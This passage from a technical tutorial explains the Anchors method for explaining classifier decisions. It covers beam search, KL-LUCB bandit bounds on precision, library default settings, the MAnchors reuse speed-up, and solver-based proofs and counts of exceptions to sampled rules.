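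τ and δ therefore limit different kinds of error. Suppose τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, and a search that meets the constraint runs 1,000 times. On average, at most 50 of the returned rules will have precision below 0.95. Each of the others can still have exceptions, in up to 5% of the copies that satisfy it. Raising τ reduces the exceptions, while lowering δ only makes it less likely that a rule has more of them than τ allows.

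### The lender's rules

Eight rules hold for the lender's applicant, including the empty rule, which has no conditions and applies to every copy.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.375 | 1 |
| Income | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Guarantor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Collateral | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income and guarantor | 1 | 0.25 |
| Income and collateral | 1 | 0.25 |
| Guarantor and collateral | 0.5 | 0.25 |
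| All three | 1 | 0.125 |

At τ = 0.7 the answer is "income", which has the highest coverage of the four rules that qualify. At any threshold above 0.75 that rule no longer qualifies, and "income and guarantor" and "income and collateral" tie for the highest coverage, so raising τ from 0.8 to 0.95 doesn't change the result here.

Anchors returns only one of the two rules, and which one the applicant sees depends on chance. The rule "income and guarantor" means only that income and a guarantor are enough, but an applicant may conclude that the guarantor was necessary. The rule does not apply to applicants without a guarantor, some of whom the lender approves. Two applicants with identical files could also receive different explanations, both correct.

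Together the two rules cover 3/8 of the copies, exactly the ones the lender approves. Neither rule can do this alone, because an anchor joins its conditions with "and", and the lender's policy contains an "or". Showing the applicant both rules would explain the decision much better than showing either one.

### Building a rule one condition at a time

With d features there are 2ᵈ possible rules, so a search can't check them all for a long text or a wide table. Ribeiro and colleagues considered generating a large dataset of copies and applying an existing rule-learning method to it, but rejected this because it would need too many queries, especially for text.

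They first describe a greedy search, which starts with the empty rule, tries adding each condition that holds for x, and keeps the extension with the highest estimated precision. It repeats this until the rule qualifies as an anchor. For the lender, the first step picks income. The search stops there at τ = 0.7, but at τ = 0.95 it adds the guarantor or the collateral.

A greedy search can't undo a choice, and the condition that looks best on its own may not belong to the best rule. Suppose a second lender approves anyone who has both a guarantor and collateral. It also approves anyone who has a stable income and at least two of four other merits, such as savings or a long tenancy. The applicant has all seven features, and each copy keeps each feature with probability 1/2.

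Income alone has precision 0.77, the guarantor or the collateral alone has 0.67, and each merit alone has 0.58, so the greedy search picks income first. The best condition to add next is one of the merits, which raises precision to 0.91. This is still below τ = 0.95, so the search adds a second merit. The resulting rule has three conditions, precision 1 and coverage 0.125. The rule "guarantor and collateral" also has precision 1, with only two conditions and twice the coverage, but the search cannot reach it after choosing income.

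The remedy in *Anchors* is a beam search, which keeps B rules at a time instead of one:

1. Extend each rule in the beam by one more condition that holds for x.
2. Discard every extension whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor found so far.
3. Keep the B extensions with the highest precision, using a bandit algorithm to decide how many queries each one gets.
4. If any of these is an anchor with higher coverage than the best so far, record it as the new best.
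5. Repeat until no extensions remain, then return the best anchor.

With B = 2, the search finds "guarantor and collateral" for the second lender, because the first step keeps one of the two alongside income. Ribeiro and colleagues used B = 10, and computing an explanation took them between a few seconds and a few minutes. For a text with 50 words, a search with B = 10 examines at most 1,950 rules of up to five words, out of about 2.4 million.

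Step 2 never discards the best rule. Adding a condition can only shrink the set of inputs that satisfy a rule, so if a rule's coverage is no higher than the best anchor's, none of its extensions can do better. This also holds for estimated coverage if the search measures every rule on the same sample, because the draws that satisfy an extended rule are then a subset of those that satisfy the original. Seldon's Alibi library uses a shared sample in this way, with 10,000 draws by default.

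### Why coverage has no guarantee

Step 3 can discard the best rule, because a rule's precision doesn't limit the precision of its extensions. Suppose the bank flags any payment that its fraud model scores above 0.5, which happens when either the card or the phone is abroad, but not both. For a payment with the card abroad and the phone at home, those two conditions together have precision 1 and coverage 0.25. Each condition alone has precision 0.5, the same as the empty rule.

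If the bank records 100 features for each payment, the other 98 conditions also have precision 0.5, so sampling noise determines which ten survive. The chance that these ten include the card or the phone is about 19%. In the other 81% of runs, any anchor the search finds later must contain at least one irrelevant condition, so its coverage is at most 0.125. A wider beam makes this less likely but needs more queries.

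The theorem that Ribeiro and colleagues cite for the beam search concerns only precision. With probability at least 1 − δ, the least precise rule kept at a step has a precision within ε of that of the least precise rule in the true top B. They used ε = 0.1. The comparison covers only the extensions generated at that step. They write that the beam search directly optimises coverage, but their algorithm supports only their weaker claim that it is more likely than the greedy search to find a rule with higher coverage.

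The search always ends, because in Ribeiro and colleagues' setting the rule that fixes every feature of x is a valid anchor. In their tests on three tabular datasets with three kinds of model, the average anchor covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of the test set. Low coverage may mean that no broad rule exists, rather than that the search failed. One person in their income data had a predicted probability of 0.57 of earning more than $50,000, and almost any change to the person's features reversed the prediction. That person's anchor used nine of the 12 features. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases, although readers may still apply it too widely.

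Showing several anchors can cover more inputs than showing one. Ribeiro and colleagues choose anchors one at a time so that together they cover as many validation inputs as possible. For boosted trees trained on reoffending data, one anchor covered 4.8% of the test set on average, while ten chosen this way covered about half.

### Length in place of coverage

Ribeiro and colleagues minimised rule length in aLIME as a measure of the reader's effort, and noted that longer rules naturally cover less. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the default Anchors code for text also minimises length, because coverage can take a lot of computation and users often have no collection of documents to measure it on.

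A longer rule that contains all of a shorter rule's conditions cannot cover more than the shorter one. If it lacks any of them, it may cover more, depending on how common the conditions are. Under the default text sampling, each word outside the rule is kept with probability 1/2, so a rule that fixes k word occurrences has coverage exactly 1/2ᵏ, and shorter anchors always have higher coverage.

Rule length is a weaker proxy for coverage if coverage means the share of real documents that contain the rule's words, as it does for Lopardo and colleagues. In one of their examples, the anchor "great", "not", "bad", "fine" covers 12% of a set of restaurant reviews. Under the coin flips, every four-word rule covers 6.25%, but among real reviews some four-word rules cover far more than others. A rule with two common words can even cover more than a rule with one rare word.

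In tabular data, a shorter rule can have much lower coverage than a longer one. Suppose one condition holds for 5% of applicants and guarantees approval by itself, while two other conditions each hold for 80% of applicants, independently of each other, and guarantee approval when they occur together. The two-condition rule covers 64% of applicants, compared with 5% for the one-condition rule.

The default settings in Alibi would return the shorter one. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text*, the reference page for text, lists a beam width of 1 and a setting that stops the search at the first valid rule. For tables, Alibi also uses a width of 1 but leaves early stopping off. The search still can't find an anchor with higher coverage, because at width 1 the only rules left to try are extensions of the anchor it has just found, and step 2 discards them all. The search can compare anchors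 by coverage only if users widen the beam.

### An exhaustive search on text

Lopardo and colleagues analysed a simpler procedure that doesn't depend on a beam. It examines every rule, keeps those with precision of at least τ, then keeps the shortest of these, and finally picks the most precise. If several remain, it chooses one at random. Their theorems about particular models assume a classifier that uses TF-IDF, which multiplies each word's count by its inverse document frequency, or IDF. If N_j of the N documents in a collection contain word j, its IDF is

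log((N + 1)/(N_j + 1)) + 1

Rare words therefore get larger values.

They also compared the default software with the exhaustive search, using estimated precisions in both. The two returned identical anchors (a Jaccard index of 1.00) for a classifier that checks for given words and for a decision tree. For a logistic model, a perceptron and a random forest, the index was 0.87 to 0.93 on restaurant reviews, which average 11 words, and 0.68 to 0.75 on Yelp reviews, which average 133. The theory therefore describes the software better on short texts.

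#### Small errors in precision

The first result is about stability. Suppose τ = 0.95, the chosen rule has precision of at least 0.9875, and every other valid rule of the same length has precision of at most 0.9625. If every precision is wrong by less than 0.0125, the exhaustive search still chooses the same rule, provided it raises the threshold by the size of the largest error. Without that adjustment, a shorter rule whose true precision is just below τ could appear to qualify.

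The condition on rival rules excludes ties, so two rules that both have precision 1, like the lender's, do not meet it however accurate the estimates are. Many rules may nearly tie when a classifier is confident.

Lopardo and colleagues also bound the number of copies needed to estimate every rule's precision to a given accuracy. For an 11-word review, their formula requires about 36,200 copies per rule to keep the error on all rules to at most 0.0125 with 95% probability. This amounts to about 74 million queries for all 2,047 non-empty rules. The result justifies studying exact precisions in theory, but doesn't give a practical sample size for the software.

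#### Words the model ignores

The exhaustive search with exact precisions never selects a rule containing a word the classifier doesn't use, because removing that word leaves the precision unchanged and makes the rule shorter.

The default software lacks this property, so a word's appearance in an anchor doesn't prove that the model uses it. Lopardo and colleagues built a logistic model with a coefficient of zero for the word "indie" and ran the software 100 times on one review. "Indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors. They suspect that the approximate search is entirely responsible, but they also point out that the exhaustive search loses the property when it uses estimated precisions. Sampling error can make a rule with an irrelevant word look precise enough.

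#### Words that occur often

The default software also drops decisive words that occur often, as with the five occurrences of "good" earlier. Lopardo and colleagues tested a model that predicts "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good". In 100 runs at τ = 0.95, the anchor usually included "very" when the word occurred four times in the review and usually omitted it when it occurred five times, as the theory predicts.

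When the model requires several words, the exhaustive search drops the most frequent ones first. If three required words occur five, six and seven times, a rule that fixes only the first has a precision of about 0.98, so the anchor contains only that word. Raising τ to 0.99 keeps a single required word in the anchor if it occurs up to six times, but the search still drops it if it occurs more often.

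#### Linear models and networks

For a linear classifier, the exhaustive search adds words in order of coefficient times IDF, starting with the largest positive value, until the rule is precise enough. It fixes every occurrence of one word before moving to the next. Suppose "excellent" has a coefficient of 2 and an IDF of 5, and "good" has a coefficient of 3 and an IDF of 2. The products are 10 and 6, so the search adds "excellent" first, even if "good" occurs more often in the review. Fixing one occurrence of a word preserves only that occurrence's contribution to the score, so the word's total count doesn't affect its rank.

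The proof replaces the exact precision with a normal approximation, which requires many distinct words and a rule no longer than half the document. It also assumes that the intercept isn't too negative. The bound on the approximation's error is very loose, at 0.7 or more for 100 distinct words. In simulations the approximation was close even for short documents, so the simulations support using it more than the bound does.

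To test the ranking on the default software, Lopardo and colleagues compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words. They did the same for neural networks, replacing the coefficients with the model's partial derivatives at the review. The table gives average Jaccard indices for the logistic model and a ten-layer network.

| Model and reviews | All positive reviews | Reviews scored below 0.75 |
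|---|---|---|
| Logistic, restaurants | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Logistic, Yelp | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Logistic, IMDB films | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Network, restaurants | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Network, Yelp | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Network, IMDB films | 0.55 | 0.81 |

The ranking predicts the software's anchors well only when the classifier is unsure. When the classifier is confident, many short rules reach τ, and the software doesn't pick the most precise of them, so its choice is largely random. For networks, the link with derivatives has been found in experiments but not proved. It still held when the researchers used a language model to replace words in 50 restaurant reviews, with an index of 0.83 for a three-layer network. However, the search took ten times as long and returned longer anchors.

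Ranking by IDF also favours anchors that cover fewer real documents. Suppose "superb" occurs in 10 of 1,000 reviews and "great" in 200, and both have the same coefficient. Their IDFs are about 5.5 and 2.6. If either word alone meets the required precision, the exhaustive search selects "superb", because fixing it gives higher precision. That anchor applies to 1% of the reviews, while "great" would apply to 20%.

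## Estimating precision with a bandit algorithm

At each step, the beam search keeps the B most precise extensions of its current rules, and it must estimate their precision by querying the model. Using the same number of queries for every rule would be wasteful, because a few dozen are often enough to eliminate a rule with precision 0.5, while distinguishing 0.93 from 0.95 can take thousands.

Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown odds. Each candidate rule is an arm, and pulling it means drawing one copy that satisfies the rule and querying the model on it. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the one for x and 0 otherwise, so an arm's average reward over unlimited pulls is the rule's precision. The aim is to identify the best arms with as few pulls as possible, rather than to maximise the total reward along the way.

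The search uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm that Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013) introduced in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. They compared two strategies. Racing samples all the remaining arms equally and drops those that have clearly lost, while "smart sampling", which KL-LUCB uses, picks the arms whose ranking is still in doubt. They found strong evidence in favour of smart sampling.

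### Bounds on a rule's precision

KL-LUCB keeps a lower and an upper bound on every rule's precision. Both depend on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two yes-or-no variables,

d(p, q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which measures how badly an observed rate p fits a true rate q. If N draws have given an agreement rate p̂, the bounds are the smallest and largest values of q for which

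N · d(p̂, q) ≤ β

The number β is the *exploration level*, and a larger β gives wider bounds. If N is fixed in advance, the chance that the true precision lies below the lower bound is at most e^(−β), and so is the chance that it lies above the upper bound. With β = 3, each chance is at most 5%.

These bounds are especially tight for rules that are nearly always right. If all N draws agree with the original prediction, then d(1, q) = log(1/q), and the lower bound is e^(−β/N). For δ = 0.05 we need β = log(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0, and the lower bound passes 0.95 once N reaches 59. We can check this directly, since a rule with precision 0.95 would produce 59 agreements in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049, just below δ.

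Hoeffding's inequality, a more common tool, would require 600 agreeing draws for the same conclusion. It amounts to replacing d(p, q) with 2(p − q)², which is never larger, as Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) note in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*. The resulting bound is only slightly looser when rates are near 0.5, but much looser when they are near 1, because it ignores how little the outcomes vary there.

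The figure of 59 draws is the best case, with no disagreements. A single disagreement raises the requirement to 113. Certifying a precision above 0.95 takes about 610 draws when the agreement rate is 0.97, and about 2,700 when it is 0.96.

### Finding the most precise rule

To find the single best rule, KL-LUCB first draws once from each candidate and then repeats these steps:

1. Take the rule with the highest agreement rate as the leader.
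2. Among the other rules, take the one with the highest upper bound as the rival.
3. If the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than ε, stop and return the leader.
4. Otherwise draw one more copy for each of the two, query the model and update the bounds.

The algorithm guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned rule's precision is within ε of the best candidate's. If every bound holds, no other rule's precision exceeds the rival's upper bound. The leader's precision is at least its own lower bound, which is at least the rival's upper bound minus ε.

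In the lender's first step, the candidates are "income", "guarantor" and "collateral", with true precisions of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose that after 20 draws each, their agreement rates are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.5. With β fixed at 3, the lower bound for income, the leading candidate, is about 0.48, and the upper bound for guarantor, its closest rival, is about 0.79. The difference of 0.31 exceeds the tolerance ε = 0.1, so the algorithm keeps sampling. If the rates stay the same, it stops at about 60 draws each, when the difference falls to ε. At 200 draws each, the bounds would be about 0.67 and 0.63 and would no longer overlap.

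### Why the exploration level has to grow

A fixed level of 3 is too low for this procedure, because the algorithm checks its bounds after every round and stops as soon as they are favourable. Suppose a rule has precision 0.94 and τ is 0.95. The chance that 59 draws all agree is 2.6%, but the chance that this happens in at least one of ten separate batches of 59, giving a false pass, is 23%. If the algorithm could keep checking forever, the estimate would eventually stray outside the bounds with probability 1 at any fixed level, by the law of the iterated logarithm.

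The bounds therefore have to hold at every possible stopping time, and for every rule at once. Aziz, Anderton and colleagues (2018), in *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence*, give a level that achieves this:

β(t, δ) = log(k₁ · n · t^γ / δ)

Here n is the number of candidate rules, t is the total number of draws so far, γ is a constant above 1, and k₁ is a constant above 2(1 + 1/(γ − 1)). The formula spreads the allowed failure probability over all the bounds. At this level, the chance that one bound fails after t draws of its rule is at most δ/(k₁ · n · t^γ). The sum of these probabilities over every t, all n rules and both bounds per rule is below δ, because the sum of 1/t^γ is at most 1 + 1/(γ − 1).

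With γ = 1.1 and k₁ = 23, the lender's level is log(1,380 · t^1.1). The table keeps the agreement rates at 0.75 and 0.55 and assumes that all three rules have had the same number of draws.

| Draws per rule | Exploration level | Lower bound for income | Upper bound for guarantor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.7 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 14.3 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 300 | 14.7 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.098 |

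The algorithm now stops at about 300 draws per rule instead of 60. The same correction applies when we certify a single rule. Certifying a precision above 0.95 takes 237 agreeing draws if we may check after every draw, compared with 59 if we fix the number beforehand.

The number of candidate rules has less effect on the level, since going from 3 rules to 50 directly adds only log(50/3), or about 2.8. The larger effect is that there are more rules to sample.

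None of these levels is the only correct one, because they come from proofs and some proofs are looser than others. *Adaptive Sampling for Coarse Ranking* (2018), which uses a related algorithm to sort arms into ranked groups, adds a log log term to its level and requires a larger constant. For the lender at 200 draws per rule, its formula gives about 21, compared with 14.3 from the other, so the same guarantee takes roughly 50% more draws. By contrast, Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos (2017), in *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing*, prove bounds that hold at every stopping time with a level that grows only like log log t. They developed these bounds to find the funniest of about 5,000 entries in the *New Yorker*'s weekly caption contest.

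### Keeping several rules, and the problem of ties

When the beam keeps B rules, the algorithm must find the top B rather than only the best one. It provisionally puts the B rules with the highest agreement rates in the top group. It then compares the rule in that group with the lowest lower bound and the rule outside it with the highest upper bound, because these two are the most likely to be misplaced. It samples from both and stops when the outside rule's upper bound exceeds the inside rule's lower bound by at most ε.

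In the lender example with B = 2, income soon secures a place in the top two, but the guarantor and the collateral both have precision 0.5 and are tied for second. If both agreement rates stay at 0.5, each bound has to come within 0.05 of its estimate. That takes about 3,400 draws for each rule, or 6,800 queries to choose between two equally good options. With ε = 0 the algorithm would probably never stop, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that a positive tolerance becomes necessary when arms tie at the boundary.

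Ties between very precise rules require far fewer draws. At the lender's next step, "income and guarantor" and "income and collateral" both have precision 1. The algorithm can stop once their lower bounds reach 0.9, which takes about 120 draws for each rule.

KL-LUCB can waste many queries when there are many irrelevant features. In the earlier fraud example, each of 100 conditions had precision 0.5 on its own. To choose ten rules with its guarantee intact, KL-LUCB would need roughly 5,000 draws for each rule, or about half a million queries in total. Any ten rules would satisfy that guarantee, so it would be worthless.

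Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that KL-LUCB can need a very large number of samples to separate two candidates. They suggest raising ε, raising δ or capping the number of samples. For the lender's tie, doubling ε to 0.2 cuts the draws per rule from about 3,400 to 750, while doubling δ to 0.1 saves only about 4%, because δ enters through a logarithm. A cap always ends the sampling but gives up the guarantee. Losing the guarantee does no harm in an exact tie, but the user can't tell an exact tie from a small real difference that the sampling has not yet resolved.

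### How the cost depends on the gaps

In the theory, the number of draws needed to tell two precisions p and q apart depends on their *Chernoff information*, D*(p, q). This is the value of d(z, p) at the rate z between p and q where d(z, p) = d(z, q). For 0.5 and 0.75, z is about 0.63 and D* is 0.035. For 0.7 and 0.75, D* is 0.0016, so telling them apart takes about 22 times as many draws.

As Mankoff and colleagues summarise the 2013 result, the number of draws KL-LUCB needs to find the best of n arms is, with high probability, at most of order

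Σ 1/D*(pᵢ, c) · log(n / (δ · D*(pᵢ, c)))

where the sum runs over all the arms and c is the most favourable dividing line between the best precision and the second best. For the best B arms, c lies between the Bth and the next. The expression makes clear where the queries go: rules far from the dividing line cost little, and the few that lie close to it account for most of the total.

Kaufmann and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any algorithm that works whatever the precisions are. Such an algorithm needs at least 46 queries on average to identify the lender's best rule with probability at least 95%. The leading term of their upper bound for KL-LUCB is about 24,000 queries. These bounds are too far apart to be much use for planning a query budget, mostly because of the constant of 24 in the upper bound. If the agreement rates matched the true precisions throughout, KL-LUCB would stop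 after about 1,300 queries at ε = 0, or 600 at ε = 0.1.

The theory does explain why KL bounds suit Anchors. Mankoff and colleagues show that when the best arm has an average reward of 1, an arm that falls short by Δ adds at most about 2/Δ to the sample complexity, compared with 1/Δ² under bounds that ignore the low variance. For a rule with precision 0.95, these terms are 40 and 400. Good anchors have precisions in this range. Early in a search, when most rules have moderate precision, the advantage largely disappears.

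### What δ covers

All ten rules in a beam could be the best available and still fall short of τ, in which case none of them is an anchor. The search therefore compares each kept rule's bounds with τ separately. If τ lies between the bounds, Ribeiro and colleagues keep sampling that rule until one of the bounds crosses τ. Sampling would probably never end for a rule whose precision equals τ, and a rule slightly above τ takes thousands of draws, as the figures for 0.96 showed.

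The selection steps and the check against τ use the same δ. If a selection step fails, the beam may lose a good rule, and the final anchor may be longer or cover less. If the check wrongly accepts a rule, the search returns one that isn't an anchor.

The selection guarantee covers one step. A search that builds a five-condition rule makes five selections, each with a failure probability of up to 0.05. By the union bound, which adds these probabilities, the chance that at least one selection fails is at most 0.25. Running each step at δ = 0.01 lowers this bound to 0.05. This adds log 5, or about 1.6, to an exploration level of about 15, so it requires only about 11% more draws.

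Checking many rules against τ creates a more serious problem, because it affects the precision the user sees. Suppose the search checks 20 rules whose precision is 0.94, with 59 draws for each. Each rule has a 2.6% chance of passing, so if the draws are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 41%. The published outline applies δ to each rule's check and returns the passing rule with the highest coverage, even if it passed by luck. Using δ/20 for each check would restore the overall 5% limit but require 117 agreeing draws instead of 59. Another remedy is to recheck the finished rule on fresh samples, where the simple 59-draw calculation is valid again.

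### Default settings

The defaults in the open-source library differ from those in the original experiments. The Alibi values in the last column come from Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base module*, the reference page for Alibi's underlying search function. The functions that users call directly can override them.

| Setting | Ribeiro and colleagues | Alibi's search function |
|---|---|---|
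| Rules kept at each step (B) | 10 | 1 |
| Tolerance in choosing rules (ε) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Allowed failure probability (δ) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Required precision (τ) | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Margin around τ | none | 0.05 |
| Draws per update of a rule | 1 | 100 |

An ε of 0.1 is large for this purpose, because when the best extension at a step has precision 0.97, the search can pick one with 0.87 and still satisfy the guarantee. Ribeiro and colleagues left the effect of these settings for future work.

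Sampling can't certify a required precision of 1, because the lower bound e^(−β/N) stays below 1 however many draws agree. Alibi's margin lets the check end when the bound is close enough to τ, so with τ = 1 a lower bound of 0.95 can be enough. A user who sets τ to 0.95 and leaves the margin at its default can therefore get a rule with a lower bound of only 0.90. In a single planned check, 29 agreeing draws would establish that bound, about half the number needed for 0.95. A user who wants τ itself to be certified can set the margin to zero, but should expect longer runs.

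Drawing 100 copies at a time suits models that process inputs in batches, but it can overshoot when a comparison needs only a few more draws.

### Reusing earlier rules

Even with a bandit algorithm, Anchors is slow on large models. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) report that one explanation can take several hours in some settings and that sampling accounts for most of the running time. Their method saves queries by starting the search from a rule it found for an earlier input.

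When the method explains an input from scratch, it stores the input with an intermediate rule whose precision has reached 0.8 but not yet the required 0.95. For each new input, it finds the most similar stored input. If the two are similar enough, it replaces each condition in the stored rule with the closest feature of the new input. For example, a rule containing "best" from one positive review might become a rule containing "nice" for another. The usual search then starts from this rule and adds conditions until its precision reaches τ, which saves one run of KL-LUCB for each step skipped.

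Yu and colleagues compared average times per explanation for several models.

| Model and task | Anchors | MAnchors | Speed-up | Fewer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), film reviews | 513 s | 58.7 s | 8.74× | 87% |
| Random forest, film reviews | 32.1 s | 18.9 s | 1.69× | 32% |
| YOLOv8, images | 61.3 s | 31.9 s | 1.92× | 47% |
| Random forest, income table | 8.51 s | 4.02 s | 2.11× | 54% |
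| Neural network, income table | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 1.87× | 51% |
| Boosted trees, income table | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 1.76× | 46% |

The gain was largest for the language model, where each query is slow. In further tests on Gemma-2-2B, a smaller language model, the speed-ups were 4.56 on film reviews and 2.91 on news articles.

Reuse makes the rules somewhat worse. For Llama, average length rose from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, with nearly the same precision. For Gemma on film reviews, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13. Yu and colleagues attribute such losses to stored inputs that differ too much from the new one, so the borrowed conditions contribute little and the search has to add others. With reuse, an explanation can also depend on which inputs the system explained earlier, and drawing more samples won't remove that variation.

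The precision check still uses the new input's own perturbations, so a poor starting rule doesn't by itself weaken the claim about τ, but a large δ does. Yu and colleagues used δ = 0.6, which they describe as the Anchors default, although Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.05. With δ = 0.6, a single planned check needs only 10 agreeing draws to certify a precision above 0.95. Both methods used the same δ, so the comparison between them is fair, but the speed-ups may differ at δ = 0.05, where each check takes more samples.

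## Getting a stronger guarantee than sampling gives

At τ = 1, an anchor with no exceptions among all possible inputs is a sufficient reason. Sampling can't prove that an anchor has no exceptions. A proof requires the model's weights or trees, written as constraints that a program can reason about, so the explainer can no longer treat the model as a black box.

### Proving that a rule has no exceptions

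A solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, use one to look for an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the rule is sufficient.

The procedure starts with all the features of x and tries to drop them one at a time, calling the solver once for each. For the lender, it might try the collateral first. No applicant with both an income and a guarantor is refused, so it drops the collateral. Some applicants with only an income are refused, so it keeps the guarantor. It also keeps the income, and returns "income and guarantor". If it had tried the guarantor first, it would have returned "income and collateral".

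The result is *subset-minimal*, meaning that removing any condition would allow an exception, but it may not be the shortest sufficient reason. For the second lender, who approves anyone with a guarantor and collateral, the procedure may drop the guarantor early and end with "income and two merits", which has one more condition than "guarantor and collateral".

The same check works for a neural network built from rectified linear units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit's weighted sum equals y − s, where y is the unit's output, neither y nor s is negative, and a binary variable forces one of them to be zero. A network with 20 units has up to 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of active and inactive units, and the solver is designed to rule out many at once.

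Ignatiev and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, allowing 30 minutes for each dataset. The table gives averages per explanation for their faster solver.

| Dataset (features) | Subset-minimal: conditions | Time | Shortest: conditions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (9) | 5.15 | 0.20 s | 4.86 | 0.41 s |
| Voting (16) | 4.56 | 0.13 s | 3.46 | 0.25 s |
| Hepatitis (19) | 11.42 | 0.06 s | 9.39 | 2.89 s |
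| Backache (32) | 19.28 | 0.85 s | not finished | – |

Across all the datasets, a subset-minimal explanation kept about 60% of the features on average, so a rule that is certain to hold is often too long to read comfortably. The problem was worse for images of handwritten digits. For a network with 784 input pixels and at most 20 hidden units, one explanation took about 53 seconds and kept 64% of the pixels. The solver found no shortest explanation within an hour. When the procedure tried to remove pixels starting from the top left corner, it kept the bottom of the picture, which was logically correct but gave the reader little information about the digit.

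The proof is easy for some models. For a linear classifier whose features can vary independently, the worst case is each free feature taking its least favourable value. Suppose a score is 5 points above the cut-off, and changing each of four features could lower it by 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Fixing the first two leaves a possible loss of 3, which can't reverse the decision. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) gives an efficient exact method for this class of models, and reports that it was much faster than Anchors, which averaged 1.55 seconds per explanation. For neural networks, *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) still uses the feature-by-feature procedure.

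### Checking sampled rules against the whole input space

A solver can also check a rule produced by another method. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva did this for LIME and Anchors. In one small example, a model classifies animals using seven features, and Anchors gives the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins" to explain the model's prediction that a pit viper is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset satisfies all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

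The model doesn't use hair or teeth. The rule's other two conditions leave five of the model's seven features free, and by the weights printed in the paper, only 3 of the 32 combinations of those five give "reptile". If all combinations were equally likely, the rule's precision would be about 0.09. Anchors draws the free features from real animals, most of which don't have odd combinations of features, so its precision estimate can be far higher.

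To repair a rule, the researchers run the same procedure but try to drop the features outside the rule first, to keep the original conditions where possible. The repaired explanation of the pit viper has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. It keeps two of the original four and has no exceptions.

They then applied the check to boosted trees, with 50 trees of depth 3 per class, and explained every distinct row of five datasets.

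| Dataset | Anchors' rules with an exception | LIME's feature sets with an exception | Average length, Anchors | Average length after repair or shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These percentages count rules with at least one exception anywhere, so they don't measure precision. Anchors allows some exceptions, but a rule fails this test if it has even one among millions of combinations. Some of those combinations may also be impossible, such as the mortgage holders without a home. The results do refute the reading that the other features "do not matter" once an anchor holds, a phrase that *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) takes from the definition of an anchor.

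The comparison between LIME and Anchors is less informative. LIME doesn't produce rules, so the researchers built one from its top features, using as many features as there were in a sufficient reason they had already computed. LIME's rules therefore usually had more conditions than Anchors' rules, which makes exceptions less likely.

Checking a rule took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average. Repair took under half a second on four datasets and 8.3 seconds on German credit, where finding the shortest explanation took 63 seconds.

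### Counting the exceptions

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured how common the exceptions are. They wrote the model, the rule and the set of allowed inputs as one logical formula. If every allowed input is equally likely, the rule's precision is the number of solutions that keep the prediction divided by the total number of solutions.

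Their models were binarised neural networks, in which every weight and activation is either −1 or 1, with about 25 neurons per layer. They generated 300 anchors at τ = 0.95 for each of three datasets. The anchors' average reported precision was above 0.99.

| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, inputs near the instance |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
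| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The second column of gaps covers only inputs that differ from the instance in at most half of the features outside the rule. On the income data, a reported precision of 0.99 corresponded to roughly 0.65 over all inputs and 0.79 over these nearby ones.

Anchors' estimate and the count refer to different distributions, because tabular Anchors copies the free features from real rows while the count gives every allowed combination the same weight. A rule can have precision 0.99 under one and 0.65 under the other without any sampling error. The researchers conclude that Anchors' estimates can be unrealistically high. Their audit is good evidence that a precision doesn't carry over to another D, but weaker evidence that the bandit algorithm estimates it badly.

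The counts are also approximate. The counting program guarantees with 80% probability that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, so the ratio of two counts could in principle be off by a factor of about 3.2. Narodytska and colleagues rely instead on earlier tests in which the typical error was about 4%. They also note that ordinary sampling can measure precision over all inputs very efficiently. Counting becomes useful when constraints on the inputs make valid samples hard to draw.

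### Proofs for text

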